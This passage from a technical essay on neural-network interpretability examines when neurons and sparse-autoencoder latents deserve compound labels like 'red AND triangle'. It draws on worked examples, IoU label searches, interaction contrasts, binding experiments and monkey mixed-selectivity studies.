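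Formulas of up to ten words raised the mean IoU to 0.099, 68% higher than with single words. Longer formulas helped little. One unit that network dissection had labelled "bullring" responded to pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and most other sports fields, though not football fields. Its IoU rose from 0.05 with one word to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten.

Mu and Andreas also read the ten-word formulas for a random sample of 128 units. They judged that 88 of the units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as several words for towers. Another 28 seemed to detect one visual pattern, even though the words in the formula had no obvious connection. The last 10 had formulas of the form "this AND NOT that", such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Only these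 10 formulas clearly narrow a concept the way "red triangle" narrows "triangle". The printed examples for the other units are mostly lists joined by OR. These figures are from 2020 and describe one small scene classifier, so they are weak evidence of how common conjunctions are in current models.

The same search also worked on a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One unit tends to fire when the first sentence contains "man" and the second does not, and it makes the model more likely to output "contradiction". No everyday word means "has 'man' in the first sentence but not in the second", so a compound label is probably the best available for this unit.

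### Blue water and lakes

In this made-up example, a compound label gets the highest score in a search, and then a single word scores higher. Suppose a unit fires on 100 images in a set of 10,000. We count whole images instead of pixels, which doesn't change the formula.

| Label | Images covered | Shared with the unit | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 400 | 90 | 410 | 0.22 |
| water AND blue | 120 | 80 | 140 | 0.57 |
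| lake | 110 | 80 | 130 | 0.62 |

"Water" covers 90 of the 100 images on which the unit fires, but also 310 on which it doesn't. Adding "AND blue" excludes ten of the 90 and 270 of the 310. If the vocabulary contains "water" and "blue" but not "lake", the search returns "water AND blue". Once somebody adds "lake", the search returns "lake" instead, although the network hasn't changed.

Mu and Andreas found real cases like this. One unit detects vertical rails, but the annotations had no word for them, so its best three-word formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes little sense without the pictures. Similarly, most of the ten-word formula for the former "bullring" unit would shrink to two words if the vocabulary included "sports field". As with Goodman's "grue", whether a description is compound depends on the vocabulary you start with.

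A single word isn't automatically the better label. "Lake" beats "water AND blue" here because it covers ten fewer wrong images, a small margin. The two labels differ on swimming pools and blue seas, which are blue water but not lakes, and on grey lakes. Testing the unit on a few dozen pictures of each would give much better evidence than the difference between 0.57 and 0.62. If the unit fires for swimming pools and not for grey lakes, the compound label is right.

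Longer formulas can also fit better by accident. Suppose the set has two pictures of ceiling fans, neither showing blue water, and the unit fires on one of them. The formula "(water AND blue) OR ceiling fan" covers 122 images and shares 81 with the unit, so its IoU is 81/141, or 0.574, slightly more than the 0.571 for "water AND blue". The unit fires on 20 of the 9,880 images without blue water. If the vocabulary had 1,000 words that each covered two of those 9,880 images, we would expect about four to improve the score by luck.

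Adding a word with OR raises the IoU whenever the ratio of firing to non-firing images or pixels, among those the word newly covers, is higher than the current IoU. This condition is very easy to meet when the current label is poor. At an IoU of 0.059, it is enough for about one in eighteen of the newly covered pixels to be in the unit's mask.

Allowing more words can never lower the best score, because the search can always keep the shorter formula. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore weak evidence that the units respond to combinations. It would help to score the winning formulas on pictures the search had not used, or to measure how much the same search gains on meaningless masks. Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to choose words to insert into sentences and patches to paste into pictures, and the model's predictions changed as they expected. This is some evidence for the formulas,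 because one that matched a unit by accident would be unlikely to help in choosing those words and patches.

A high IoU can be uninformative too. Mu and Andreas print formulas for four units in the language model. The formula with by far the highest IoU, 0.586, belongs to a unit they describe as "unclear". It requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", and nearly every pair of sentences meets these conditions. A label that covers almost every input gets an IoU close to the share of inputs on which the unit fires, so it will seem to fit any unit that fires often enough.

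The threshold can produce a conjunctive label for a unit that doesn't respond to a conjunction. In a hypothetical dataset, water covers 4% of the pixels and blue water covers 1%. A unit responds to all water, but a little more strongly when the water is blue. Its mask, the top 0.5% of pixels, is entirely on water, and 80% of the mask is on blue water. The IoU is then 0.5/4, about 0.13, for "water" and 0.4/1.1, about 0.36, for "water AND blue". The unit gets the compound label, even though it is also active on grey water, just below the threshold. Some later methods divide a unit's activations into several ranges and label each range separately, which would reveal the unit's response to grey water.

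### Better searches and larger vocabularies

Beam search can miss the best formula, especially when it is a conjunction of broad properties. For a unit that fires only for red triangles in the set of fifteen coloured shapes, "red" has an IoU of 1/3, "triangle" has 1/5, and "red AND triangle" has 1. In a much larger vocabulary, ten narrower words might all score higher than both "red" and "triangle". Neither word would then make the short list, so the search would never try them together.

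La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. It separates the pixels that have one annotation from those that have several. For pixels with one annotation, it calculates exactly how joining two labels changes their overlap with the unit. For the others, it calculates limits. For example, "A AND B" cannot share more pixels with the unit than either A or B does alone. The algorithm uses these limits to calculate the highest IoU that a partial formula could still reach, and skips formulas that cannot be the best. It takes about as long as exhaustive beam search. They used it to show that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the explanations from beam search were not the best available. Overlap matters because "A AND B" covers nothing if A and B never occur in the same place.

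So some published compound labels are wrong even by the standard that produced them. But "optimal" here only means the highest IoU for a given mask and vocabulary. An optimal label can still be missing a word that the vocabulary lacks, or include one that matches by chance. The search also limits the form of the formulas, because it adds one word at a time. No such formula can pick out exactly the black circles and white triangles from Olah's example, because that requires joining two conjunctions with OR.

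Researchers now also rely less on fixed word lists. La Rosa and Gilpin note that a second model can now produce the annotations, an approach they tried in 2025. A researcher who suspects that a unit detects lakes can then test "lake" without paying people to mark lakes in thousands of pictures. Other methods drop the list and have a language model describe the unit in free text. This mostly solves the problem of missing words but makes label length harder to control, because an English phrase can contain any number of implicit ANDs and ORs.

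### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous unit with a compound label is the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1, which Google built in 2014. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* gives its number as 4e:55. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses it as a standard example of a polysemantic neuron. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* lists cat legs, as well as cat faces and car fronts, among the things it responds to, and gives the usual view that no shared feature of cats and cars explains the combination. In Mu and Andreas's notation, its label would be "cat face OR cat leg OR car front".

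Cammarata's V-shape interpretation comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In the essay, Cammarata describes returning to a familiar grid of pictures and, for the first time, spending a few seconds considering what one thing they might all show. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow to a point. In the essay as quoted by thezvi, Cammarata reports often getting unstuck by asking how to describe a neuron to someone without using groups of nouns, and now counts more than a hundred neurons in Inception v1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

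"V shape" is shorter than the list and, more importantly, correctly predicts new cases. The neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and the label "cat or car" would not have led anyone to expect the pool table. The neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, as Hindustan Times reports, and rounded shapes lower its activation. The dobermann is a useful case because its face is an animal's, like a cat's, but lacks the V shape.

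According to HeadTopics, Cammarata then qualified the claim in a 30 October revision to the essay, explaining that the neuron does still detect cats and cars and that the V is the feature they share. The neuron may respond to any V, and cats and cars may just be common sources of Vs in the pictures. Or it may respond much more to a cat's face than to an equally sharp chevron, in which case "V shape" is too broad and the best label is compound again, something like "V shape, especially on a cat or a car". Drawings that vary the shape and the object separately would be a good way to decide between these possibilities. The cat legs in the older description also need explaining.

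### What counts as one main job

Cammarata makes a similar argument about language models. One neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. This looked like an arbitrary mixture until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found more "pr" words. Cammarata calls a less tidy pattern *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

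In the audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. According to a note on these figures, they depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a Titanic neuron's strong activations are about the Titanic, while its weak ones also include other voyages and steam engines. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered.

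Some neurons need long descriptions. One tracks the righteous feeling of someone whose bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. A formula for this would need at least four parts: a purchase, a low price, a better result than the expensive option, and the righteousness. thezvi summarizes this as "Neurons are compound words in German." He also recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because he argues that the meanings must be similar within the network.

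IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, who called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda's complaint about a loose standard is strongest when applied to the word "one". If a four-part description and a group of three meanings can each count as one job, then the 90% figure does not measure how many neurons have a single concept. But this does not affect Cammarata's more important claim, that the inputs that share a neuron are seldom unrelated. Under the older approach, "pr" in three encodings counted as three things because nobody had decoded them.

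The new approach also carries a risk, because a clever enough reader can find something in common between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and suggests that the link is Italy, which produces them all. If so, the neuron should also fire for other Italian products, but not for German sports cars. Unless someone checks this, "Italian products" only summarizes the original list.

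Cammarata's colleagues have since tried to test their descriptions in this way. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) agree that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a concept, so they group a neuron's activations by function, based on the earlier neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use its output. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single such group, or one group that mattered far more than the rest, though some were "genuinely polysemantic".

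AI agents then ran experiments and wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is weaker evidence for the details of a label than it sounds, because random text contains few near misses. In the lake example, suppose we test each label on an even mix of images that activate the unit and random images that don't. "Water" is right about 90% of the first group and about 97% of the second, for an average of 93%. "Water AND blue" is right about 80% and almost 100%, for an average of 90%, and "lake" gets almost the same. So "water", which had by far the worst IoU, does best on this test. To test whether "blue" belongs in the label, we would need many images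 of water that is not blue. The text-writing result is more persuasive, since a description that left out an important condition would probably not lead a model to write such extreme examples.

Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labelling the two neurons separately would then miss the conjunction, however good the labels were. This is hard to rule out because so many neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty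 times as many as the smallest.

### Labelling a neuron by its output

All these labels describe what makes a unit fire, but one can also label a neuron by what it does when it fires. In a language model, an MLP neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the *residual stream*, the running total that later layers read. The activation changes only the size and sign of this contribution. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, interpret neurons through these vectors and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

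Shone and Dunlap open with a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output. It looks as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron if judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description based on what activates it did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

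This is good evidence against arbitrary mixtures in what neurons write, but it does not show that each neuron responds to one kind of input. The John neuron responds to at least two. The tool and the evangelist have only a name in common, so "John" may not be a concept they share. Still, "John" describes the neuron's effect more simply and accurately than "password cracking OR Gospel authorship".

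The same could be true of a conjunction. A neuron might fire only when a text describes something red and triangular, and always contribute "warning sign". "Red and triangular" would then describe when the neuron acts, and "warning sign" what it does. Cammarata has also moved toward this view. Hyperdimensional quotes a passage in which Cammarata compares neurons to control flow, the part of a program that decides which steps run, and says that whether a neuron is monosemantic is "almost the wrong question" compared with what it lets through.

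Labels that combine what activates a neuron with what it contributes are already somewhat useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons on both counts and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

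## Testing whether the unit responds to the conjunction itself

A label search that relies mainly on strong activations can return "red AND triangle" both for a unit that adds up evidence for the two features and for a unit that stays off unless both are present. To tell these units apart, a researcher has to measure how each responds when only one feature is present.

### Presenting the features alone and together

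Two features, A and B, give four cases: neither, A alone, B alone, and both. The *interaction contrast* combines the unit's four responses into one number:

contrast = (both) − (A alone) − (B alone) + (neither)

The contrast is the difference B makes when A is present, minus the difference B makes when A is absent. If the effects of the two features simply add, the contrast is zero.

A unit might compute ReLU(A + B − b), where A and B are each 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The unit responds only when A + B exceeds b.

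| b | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With b = 0 the unit computes a plain sum, and with b = 1 it responds only to the conjunction. With b = 0.5 it is in between, responding to either feature alone but three times as strongly to both.

In every row, the unit responds most strongly to A and B together. Someone who looked only at the top-activating examples would see red triangles for all four units and couldn't tell the sum from the conjunction.

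The contrast can also mislead on its own, so it is safer to report all four responses. It is 0.5 for both b = 0.5 and b = 1.5, although only the second unit does not respond to either feature alone. Dividing the contrast by the response to both features gives 1/3 for the first unit and 1 for the second. A unit that responds to "both or neither", with responses 1, 0, 0, 1, has a contrast of 2, and a unit for "A or B", with responses 0, 1, 1, 1, has a contrast of −1.

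"Red alone" also needs some care, because a red thing always has some shape. With five colours and three shapes, the researcher can compare a red triangle with each pairing of the four other colours and two other shapes, which gives eight sets of four pictures. A red-triangle unit should have a positive contrast in all eight. Near misses, such as an orange triangle, are also useful. If the unit responds just as much to the orange triangle, the contrast between red and orange is zero, and "warm-coloured triangle" is probably a better label.

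Photographs that differ in only one respect are hard to find, so *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic image pairs that differ in exactly one attribute to check whether the matching latent changes.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran something close to the four-way test on language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They chose 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different apart. They looked for neurons that fire on the phrase but not on either word without the other. For every phrase, they found many neurons that fit this pattern almost perfectly.

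These neurons do respond to conjunctions, but the phrases are poor labels for them, because on a much wider range of text the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated word combinations. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the "prime factors" neuron on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe". For "social security", adding up three such neurons separated the phrase almost completely from everything else they observed, so a direction is a better unit for that conjunction than a single neuron. A positive contrast therefore shows that a unit responds to this conjunction, but not how many others it responds to.

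Adding a feature can also turn a unit off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put nouns into the sentence "This is a …", then added up to five adjectives. If features accumulated, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Wide sparse autoencoders behaved roughly like this in a toy model with known features. In real language models, typically 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun switched off, and more switched off as adjectives were added. A latent that is on for "shovel" and off for "yellow shovel" has responded to the combination "shovel and not yellow", which few people would think to test. Part of this effect may come from the autoencoders.

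### How the contrast depends on scale

The contrast depends on the scale used to measure the response. Squaring the responses of the plain sum turns 0, 1, 1, 2 into 0, 1, 1, 4 and raises the contrast from 0 to 2. Taking square roots gives 0, 1, 1, 1.41 and a contrast of about −0.59. Neither change affects the order of the responses, so the unit's top examples stay the same even though the measured interaction can appear, disappear or change sign.

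Multiplying every response by the same number is harmless, because it multiplies the contrast by that number too. Logarithms, ranks and probabilities are riskier. The best default is probably the raw activation, since the next layer multiplies it by fixed weights. (The same choice arises when one applies the contrast to a model's outputs, as *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) does in asking whether the effects of several latents add up.)

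Some results don't depend on the scale. If the responses are 0, 0, 0, 1, applying any increasing function f to them gives a contrast of f(1) − f(0) − f(0) + f(0) = f(1) − f(0), which is always positive. The convincing evidence for a conjunction is therefore a unit that responds to both features together but stays at its resting level for either alone. A unit that responds moderately to each feature, and responds to both together slightly more than the sum of those two responses, is much weaker evidence.

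The contrast also depends on where in the calculation one measures it. Before the ReLU, the example unit's value is A + B − b, which gives −b, 1 − b, 1 − b and 2 − b for the four combinations of A and B. Their contrast is zero for any b because the unit has only added the features, and the threshold then creates the conjunction. In a real network, comparing the contrast before and after a neuron's non-linear function helps locate where the features combine. If the contrast is already positive before the function, an earlier layer has combined them.

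The same calculation gives a contrast of zero for the "red triangle" direction in the parts code, which is the sum of the red and triangle neurons and has responses of 0, 1, 1 and 2. A probe's yes-or-no answers, 0, 0, 0 and 1, have a contrast of 1, but that contrast comes from the threshold the researcher supplied. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that real models often store combinations through separate neurons for their parts. They found separate neurons for whether a person is alive, for gender and for sport, and they think a model is more likely to represent a living female soccer player with three such neurons than with a single neuron for that combination.

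### What top examples hide

A second weakness of top examples is that they depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from each dataset would have justified a confident label on their own, but the pattern changed between datasets. The top sentences asked about the meaning of songs in a set of Quora questions, described dated historical events in Wikipedia, and had people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases in novels.

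Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a coherent set of top examples is hardly any evidence that a direction is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute part of this apparent coherence to the layout of the activation space, where similar sentences are close together and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other.

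A unit can appear to respond to a conjunction only because the features are correlated in the dataset. If most of the triangles are red warning signs, the top examples for a unit that responds to any triangle will mostly be red triangles. Testing the unit on triangles of other colors and on red shapes that aren't triangles breaks the correlation.

Automatic labels have these problems too, and the usual way of scoring labels can miss them. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the highest-scoring labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. On average, a neuron fired for 64% of the texts that fitted its label, and 50% of the texts it fired for fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a "Wednesday" but not for a "Thursday".

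They also work out how easily a wrong label can get a perfect score when the test has few near misses. The score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

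Newer tests create the missing cases. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, then measured how many of them activated it. Most of the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores fired on more than half of the new texts, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges saw some of the texts that failed to activate the latent and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. A latent that misses such texts may have a further condition that nobody has noticed, so that what looks like "A and B" is really "A and B and something else".

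In other cases the existing label leaves out half of a conjunction. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit this label did not activate the latent, which instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. This seems like a clear conjunction, but confirming it would require testing "Hates" outside film titles and other verbs inside them. The example was chosen to promote the paper's own labelling method, so it is little evidence of how common such mistakes are.

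The largest of these tests concerns latents that seem to detect reasoning. Texts in which a model reasons step by step also contain stock phrases such as "Let's break down", so the reasoning and the phrasing nearly always occur together. To separate them, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the latents that best distinguished reasoning from other text. For each latent, they inserted a few of the tokens that activate it most strongly into text without any reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the latents responded, counting small effects. In the three main models, 23% to 66% showed a large effect.

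A language model then wrote both kinds of counterexample for 248 of the latents that had passed: text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed this test. The test is demanding, because the search could run for ten rounds and a latent that tracked reasoning in nearly all ordinary text might still fail. But the result undermines the label "reasoning" for these latents, and the same two kinds of counterexample would be a good test of any proposed conjunction.

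### Something red, something triangular, or one thing that is both

When a picture can contain several objects, a unit can pass the four-way test without requiring that any one object have both properties. Let A be 1 if something in the picture is red and B be 1 if something is triangular, with each 0 otherwise. The unit ReLU(A + B − 1) then has a contrast of 1, but it also fires for a red square next to a blue triangle.

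A researcher can test whether a unit responds to the conjunction itself by using pairs of pictures with the colours swapped. One picture shows a red triangle and a blue square, and the other shows a blue triangle and a red square. Both contain the same colours and shapes, so a unit that responds only to the first must depend on which colour goes with which shape. The researcher should also vary where the objects are, or a unit for "red on the left" could pass the test. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) takes a similar precaution when testing whether models represent which shape is in which position. The picture to be matched and the correct answer have no colours in common, so a model cannot find the answer by matching colours.

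Cognitive scientists call the task of keeping track of which features belong together the *binding problem*. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) explain in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* why it is a problem for any network that represents a scene by adding feature vectors. A duck perched on a capybara gets the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck. Likewise, the parts code represents both pictures in the swapped pair as red + triangle + blue + square, so no later calculation can tell them apart.

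A network could solve this with a separate feature for each colour-shape pair, but there are alternatives. One is to transform each object's vector with its own matrix before adding:

M₁(red + triangle) + M₂(blue + square)

Swapping the colours now changes the total. The network has features for "red in the first slot" and "triangle in the first slot", but none for red triangles. A second option is to tag red and triangle with the same arbitrary identifier, as a database does to link two records. A third is to multiply every colour entry by every shape entry. The product of A and B is 0, 0, 0, 1 in the four cases, so this code consists of conjunctions, but it needs far more numbers. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural.

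Some evidence suggests that language models use tags. According to *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), they attach an abstract identifier to each entity and to its attribute, and the identifier does not depend on what the entity or attribute is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that models look things up by the content of the words as well as by position. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports that models that handle both images and text use identifiers based on location, and traces the models' binding errors to failures of this system.

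Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, compared two kinds of code in one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, by measuring how similar its internal vectors were for objects of different colours and shapes. In a parts code, the vector for a red triangle should be somewhat similar to the vector for a red square. In a pair code, it should be no more similar to the vector for a red square than to the vector for a blue circle. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the parts pattern and 0.63 with the pair pattern.

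The 0.63 is not necessarily evidence of some conjunctive coding as well, because the two ideal patterns resemble each other. In both, every object is most similar to itself. For the fifteen coloured shapes, if objects that share one feature count as half similar, the two patterns correlate at 0.63, so a code made purely of parts could produce a similar figure. Such a code would also explain the model's mistakes. When the model searched for a target among other objects, it attended mainly to those that shared a feature with the target. Training models to point to objects one at a time, by writing down their coordinates, eliminated the binding errors.

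A final experiment, from *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), measured how much binding information the vision model DINOv2-Large holds and in what form. The researchers showed the model pictures of 18 coloured shapes. The model produces one vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole picture. A list of the colours and shapes present leaves some uncertainty about which objects are present, and the researchers measured how much of that uncertainty a probe could remove.

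A linear probe on the summary vector removed 0.8% of it. A quadratic probe, which can multiply activations together, removed 37.9%, and a deep network removed only slightly more, 42.4%. On the patch vectors, a probe that could focus on the relevant patches removed 94.1%. The summary vector is therefore more than a plain sum, since no probe could have recovered the pairings from a plain sum. But a weighted sum of its activations recovers almost nothing about the pairings, so the probe had to do the multiplication itself. This is strong evidence against single directions for combinations like "red triangle" in that vector. The results show that probes can recover the pairings, but not whether DINOv2 uses them.

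A model's ability to say which shape is red is weak evidence that a candidate red-triangle unit responds to the conjunction, because the model could instead use tags, slots or attention to one place at a time.

### Conjunctive responses in monkeys

Neuroscientists have worked with conjunctive responses for much longer. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), an influential study by Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, gives these responses a role that has little to do with concepts. The researchers analysed recordings from 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember both the objects and their order. They then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it by looking at the objects in turn. There were 24 conditions, because four possible objects give twelve ordered pairs and each pair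 was used in both kinds of test.

Many of the neurons had *mixed selectivity*, meaning that their responses depended on more than one aspect of the task. If the effects of the aspects add, the selectivity is linear and the interaction contrast is zero. If the contrast is not zero, it is nonlinear. (Some writers use the term more loosely. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, use it for polysemantic neurons.)

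Nonlinear mixed selectivity matters because it raises the number of dimensions that a population's responses occupy. Across the four cases, the responses of two neurons, one for A and one for B, form the corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Adding a third neuron that computes A + B gives four points in three dimensions, but they still lie in a plane. The same is true however many neurons with zero contrast are added. A neuron with nonzero contrast lifts one corner out of the plane. A red-triangle unit does this, so a single later neuron can compute all 16 conditions on red and triangle instead of only 14.

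This also works for units that don't compute exact conjunctions. For example, the unit with b = 0.5 responds to either feature alone. A later neuron with weights of 1 on A, 1 on B and −1.5 on this unit receives 0 for neither feature, 0.25 for one and −0.25 for both, so a threshold of 0.1 makes it fire for exactly one feature. A neuron for "A or B" would be just as useful as this unit. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups, and the number a later neuron can compute depends on the dimension of the responses it receives.

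Rigotti and colleagues found that the dimension was close to its maximum when the monkeys performed correctly and fell when they made errors. In the error trials, the recordings still contained the identities of the two objects, but the nonlinear part of the mixed selectivity had changed. This is good evidence that the combinations were helping the animals do the task, although the study correlated neural activity with errors and did not manipulate the neurons.

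Their explanation does not require any neuron to stand for a combination that deserves a name. The responses were varied and looked disorderly, and on this account the variety makes them useful because later neurons can compute more from them. Neurons with randomly chosen weights can raise the dimension of the responses in the same way. A positive contrast in a red-triangle unit could have the same explanation, even if the unit also passes the test with swapped pairs.

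## Ruling out conjunctions produced by the sparse autoencoder

An SAE latent can pass the four-way test for a conjunction even if the network stores colour and shape separately. Suppose the network's activation vector for a red triangle is the sum of the red direction and the triangle direction. A latent whose encoder computes ReLU(red + triangle − 1) has an interaction contrast of 1, but this contrast comes from the SAE's threshold, and the original network may have no similar threshold.

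A *composed latent* stands for a combination of features that the network may represent separately. An encoder can easily build one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that, for a finite set of inputs, a single ReLU latent can separate some activation vectors from the rest exactly when the smallest convex region around them does not touch the smallest convex region around the rest. In the parts code, the point for each of the fifteen coloured shapes is a corner of the smallest convex region around all fifteen, so the encoder can give any shape its own latent, and the sparsity penalty encourages this.

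### One latent or two

Suppose the directions for red and triangle are at right angles, and both features are present with strength 1. If each feature has its own latent, both latents have an activation of 1, and the L1 penalty (the sum of the activations) is 2. A composed latent points along the diagonal between the two directions. Its direction has length 1, like every other latent's, so it needs an activation of √2, about 1.41, to produce the same vector. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation vector perfectly, but the one with the composed latent has a 29% lower penalty.

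Combining more features in one latent reduces the sparsity penalty by more. Three features add 3 to the penalty when each has its own latent, but √3, about 1.73, when one latent represents them all. For four features, the penalty falls from 4 to 2. Combining features also helps in some newer SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations, because it uses fewer latents. A *TopK* SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest activations for each input, so replacing two latents with one composed latent allows another to be active.

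Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, showed how the sparsity penalty could distort a small dictionary. Suppose an SAE has three latents for three features: red and triangle, which are common and often occur together, and striped, which is rare. One possible dictionary has a latent for each feature. Another has latents for "red without triangle", "triangle without red" and "red triangle", and none for "striped". The second dictionary makes an error whenever stripes appear but has a lower penalty for every red triangle.

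Suppose red triangles make up 20% of the inputs and λ, the weight on the penalty, is 0.1. The composed latent then lowers the penalty by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.59, or about 0.012 per input. Each time stripes appear, leaving them out adds 1 to the reconstruction error and takes 0.1 off the penalty. The second dictionary, which has no latent for stripes, therefore has the lower loss if stripes appear on fewer than about 1.3% of inputs. Till argued that more latents would not necessarily help, because the strengths of red and triangle can vary. The SAE might use the extra latents for other mixtures of the two, such as "very red and slightly triangular".

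Till's main example was the word "the". Bricken and colleagues had found hundreds of latents for "the" in particular contexts, such as mathematical prose or physics writing. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while the one with 16,384 had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the network's real features might be even more specific, and that a small SAE summarises them.

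Till suggested almost the opposite, that the network has one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and that a wider SAE has room for more combinations of them. If the SAE has a latent for "the" in each context where it occurs, it doesn't need a general latent for "the". So the absence of a general latent isn't evidence that the network lacks the general feature.

Both explanations fit the list of latents equally well, so Till proposed checking whether the direction for "the in mathematical prose" is roughly the direction for "the" plus the direction for mathematical prose. Till also proposed a penalty on latents with similar directions, which should discourage "the in mathematics" and "the in physics" from coexisting. A commenter tried a version of this penalty on a one-layer model and found that it reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828. This result doesn't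 show that the penalty recovers the network's own features.

### A toy experiment and its critics

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on data whose features they had chosen. Each input combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another, like a picture that is either red or blue and shows either a circle or a triangle. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with red and blue at opposite ends of one axis and circle and triangle at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations.

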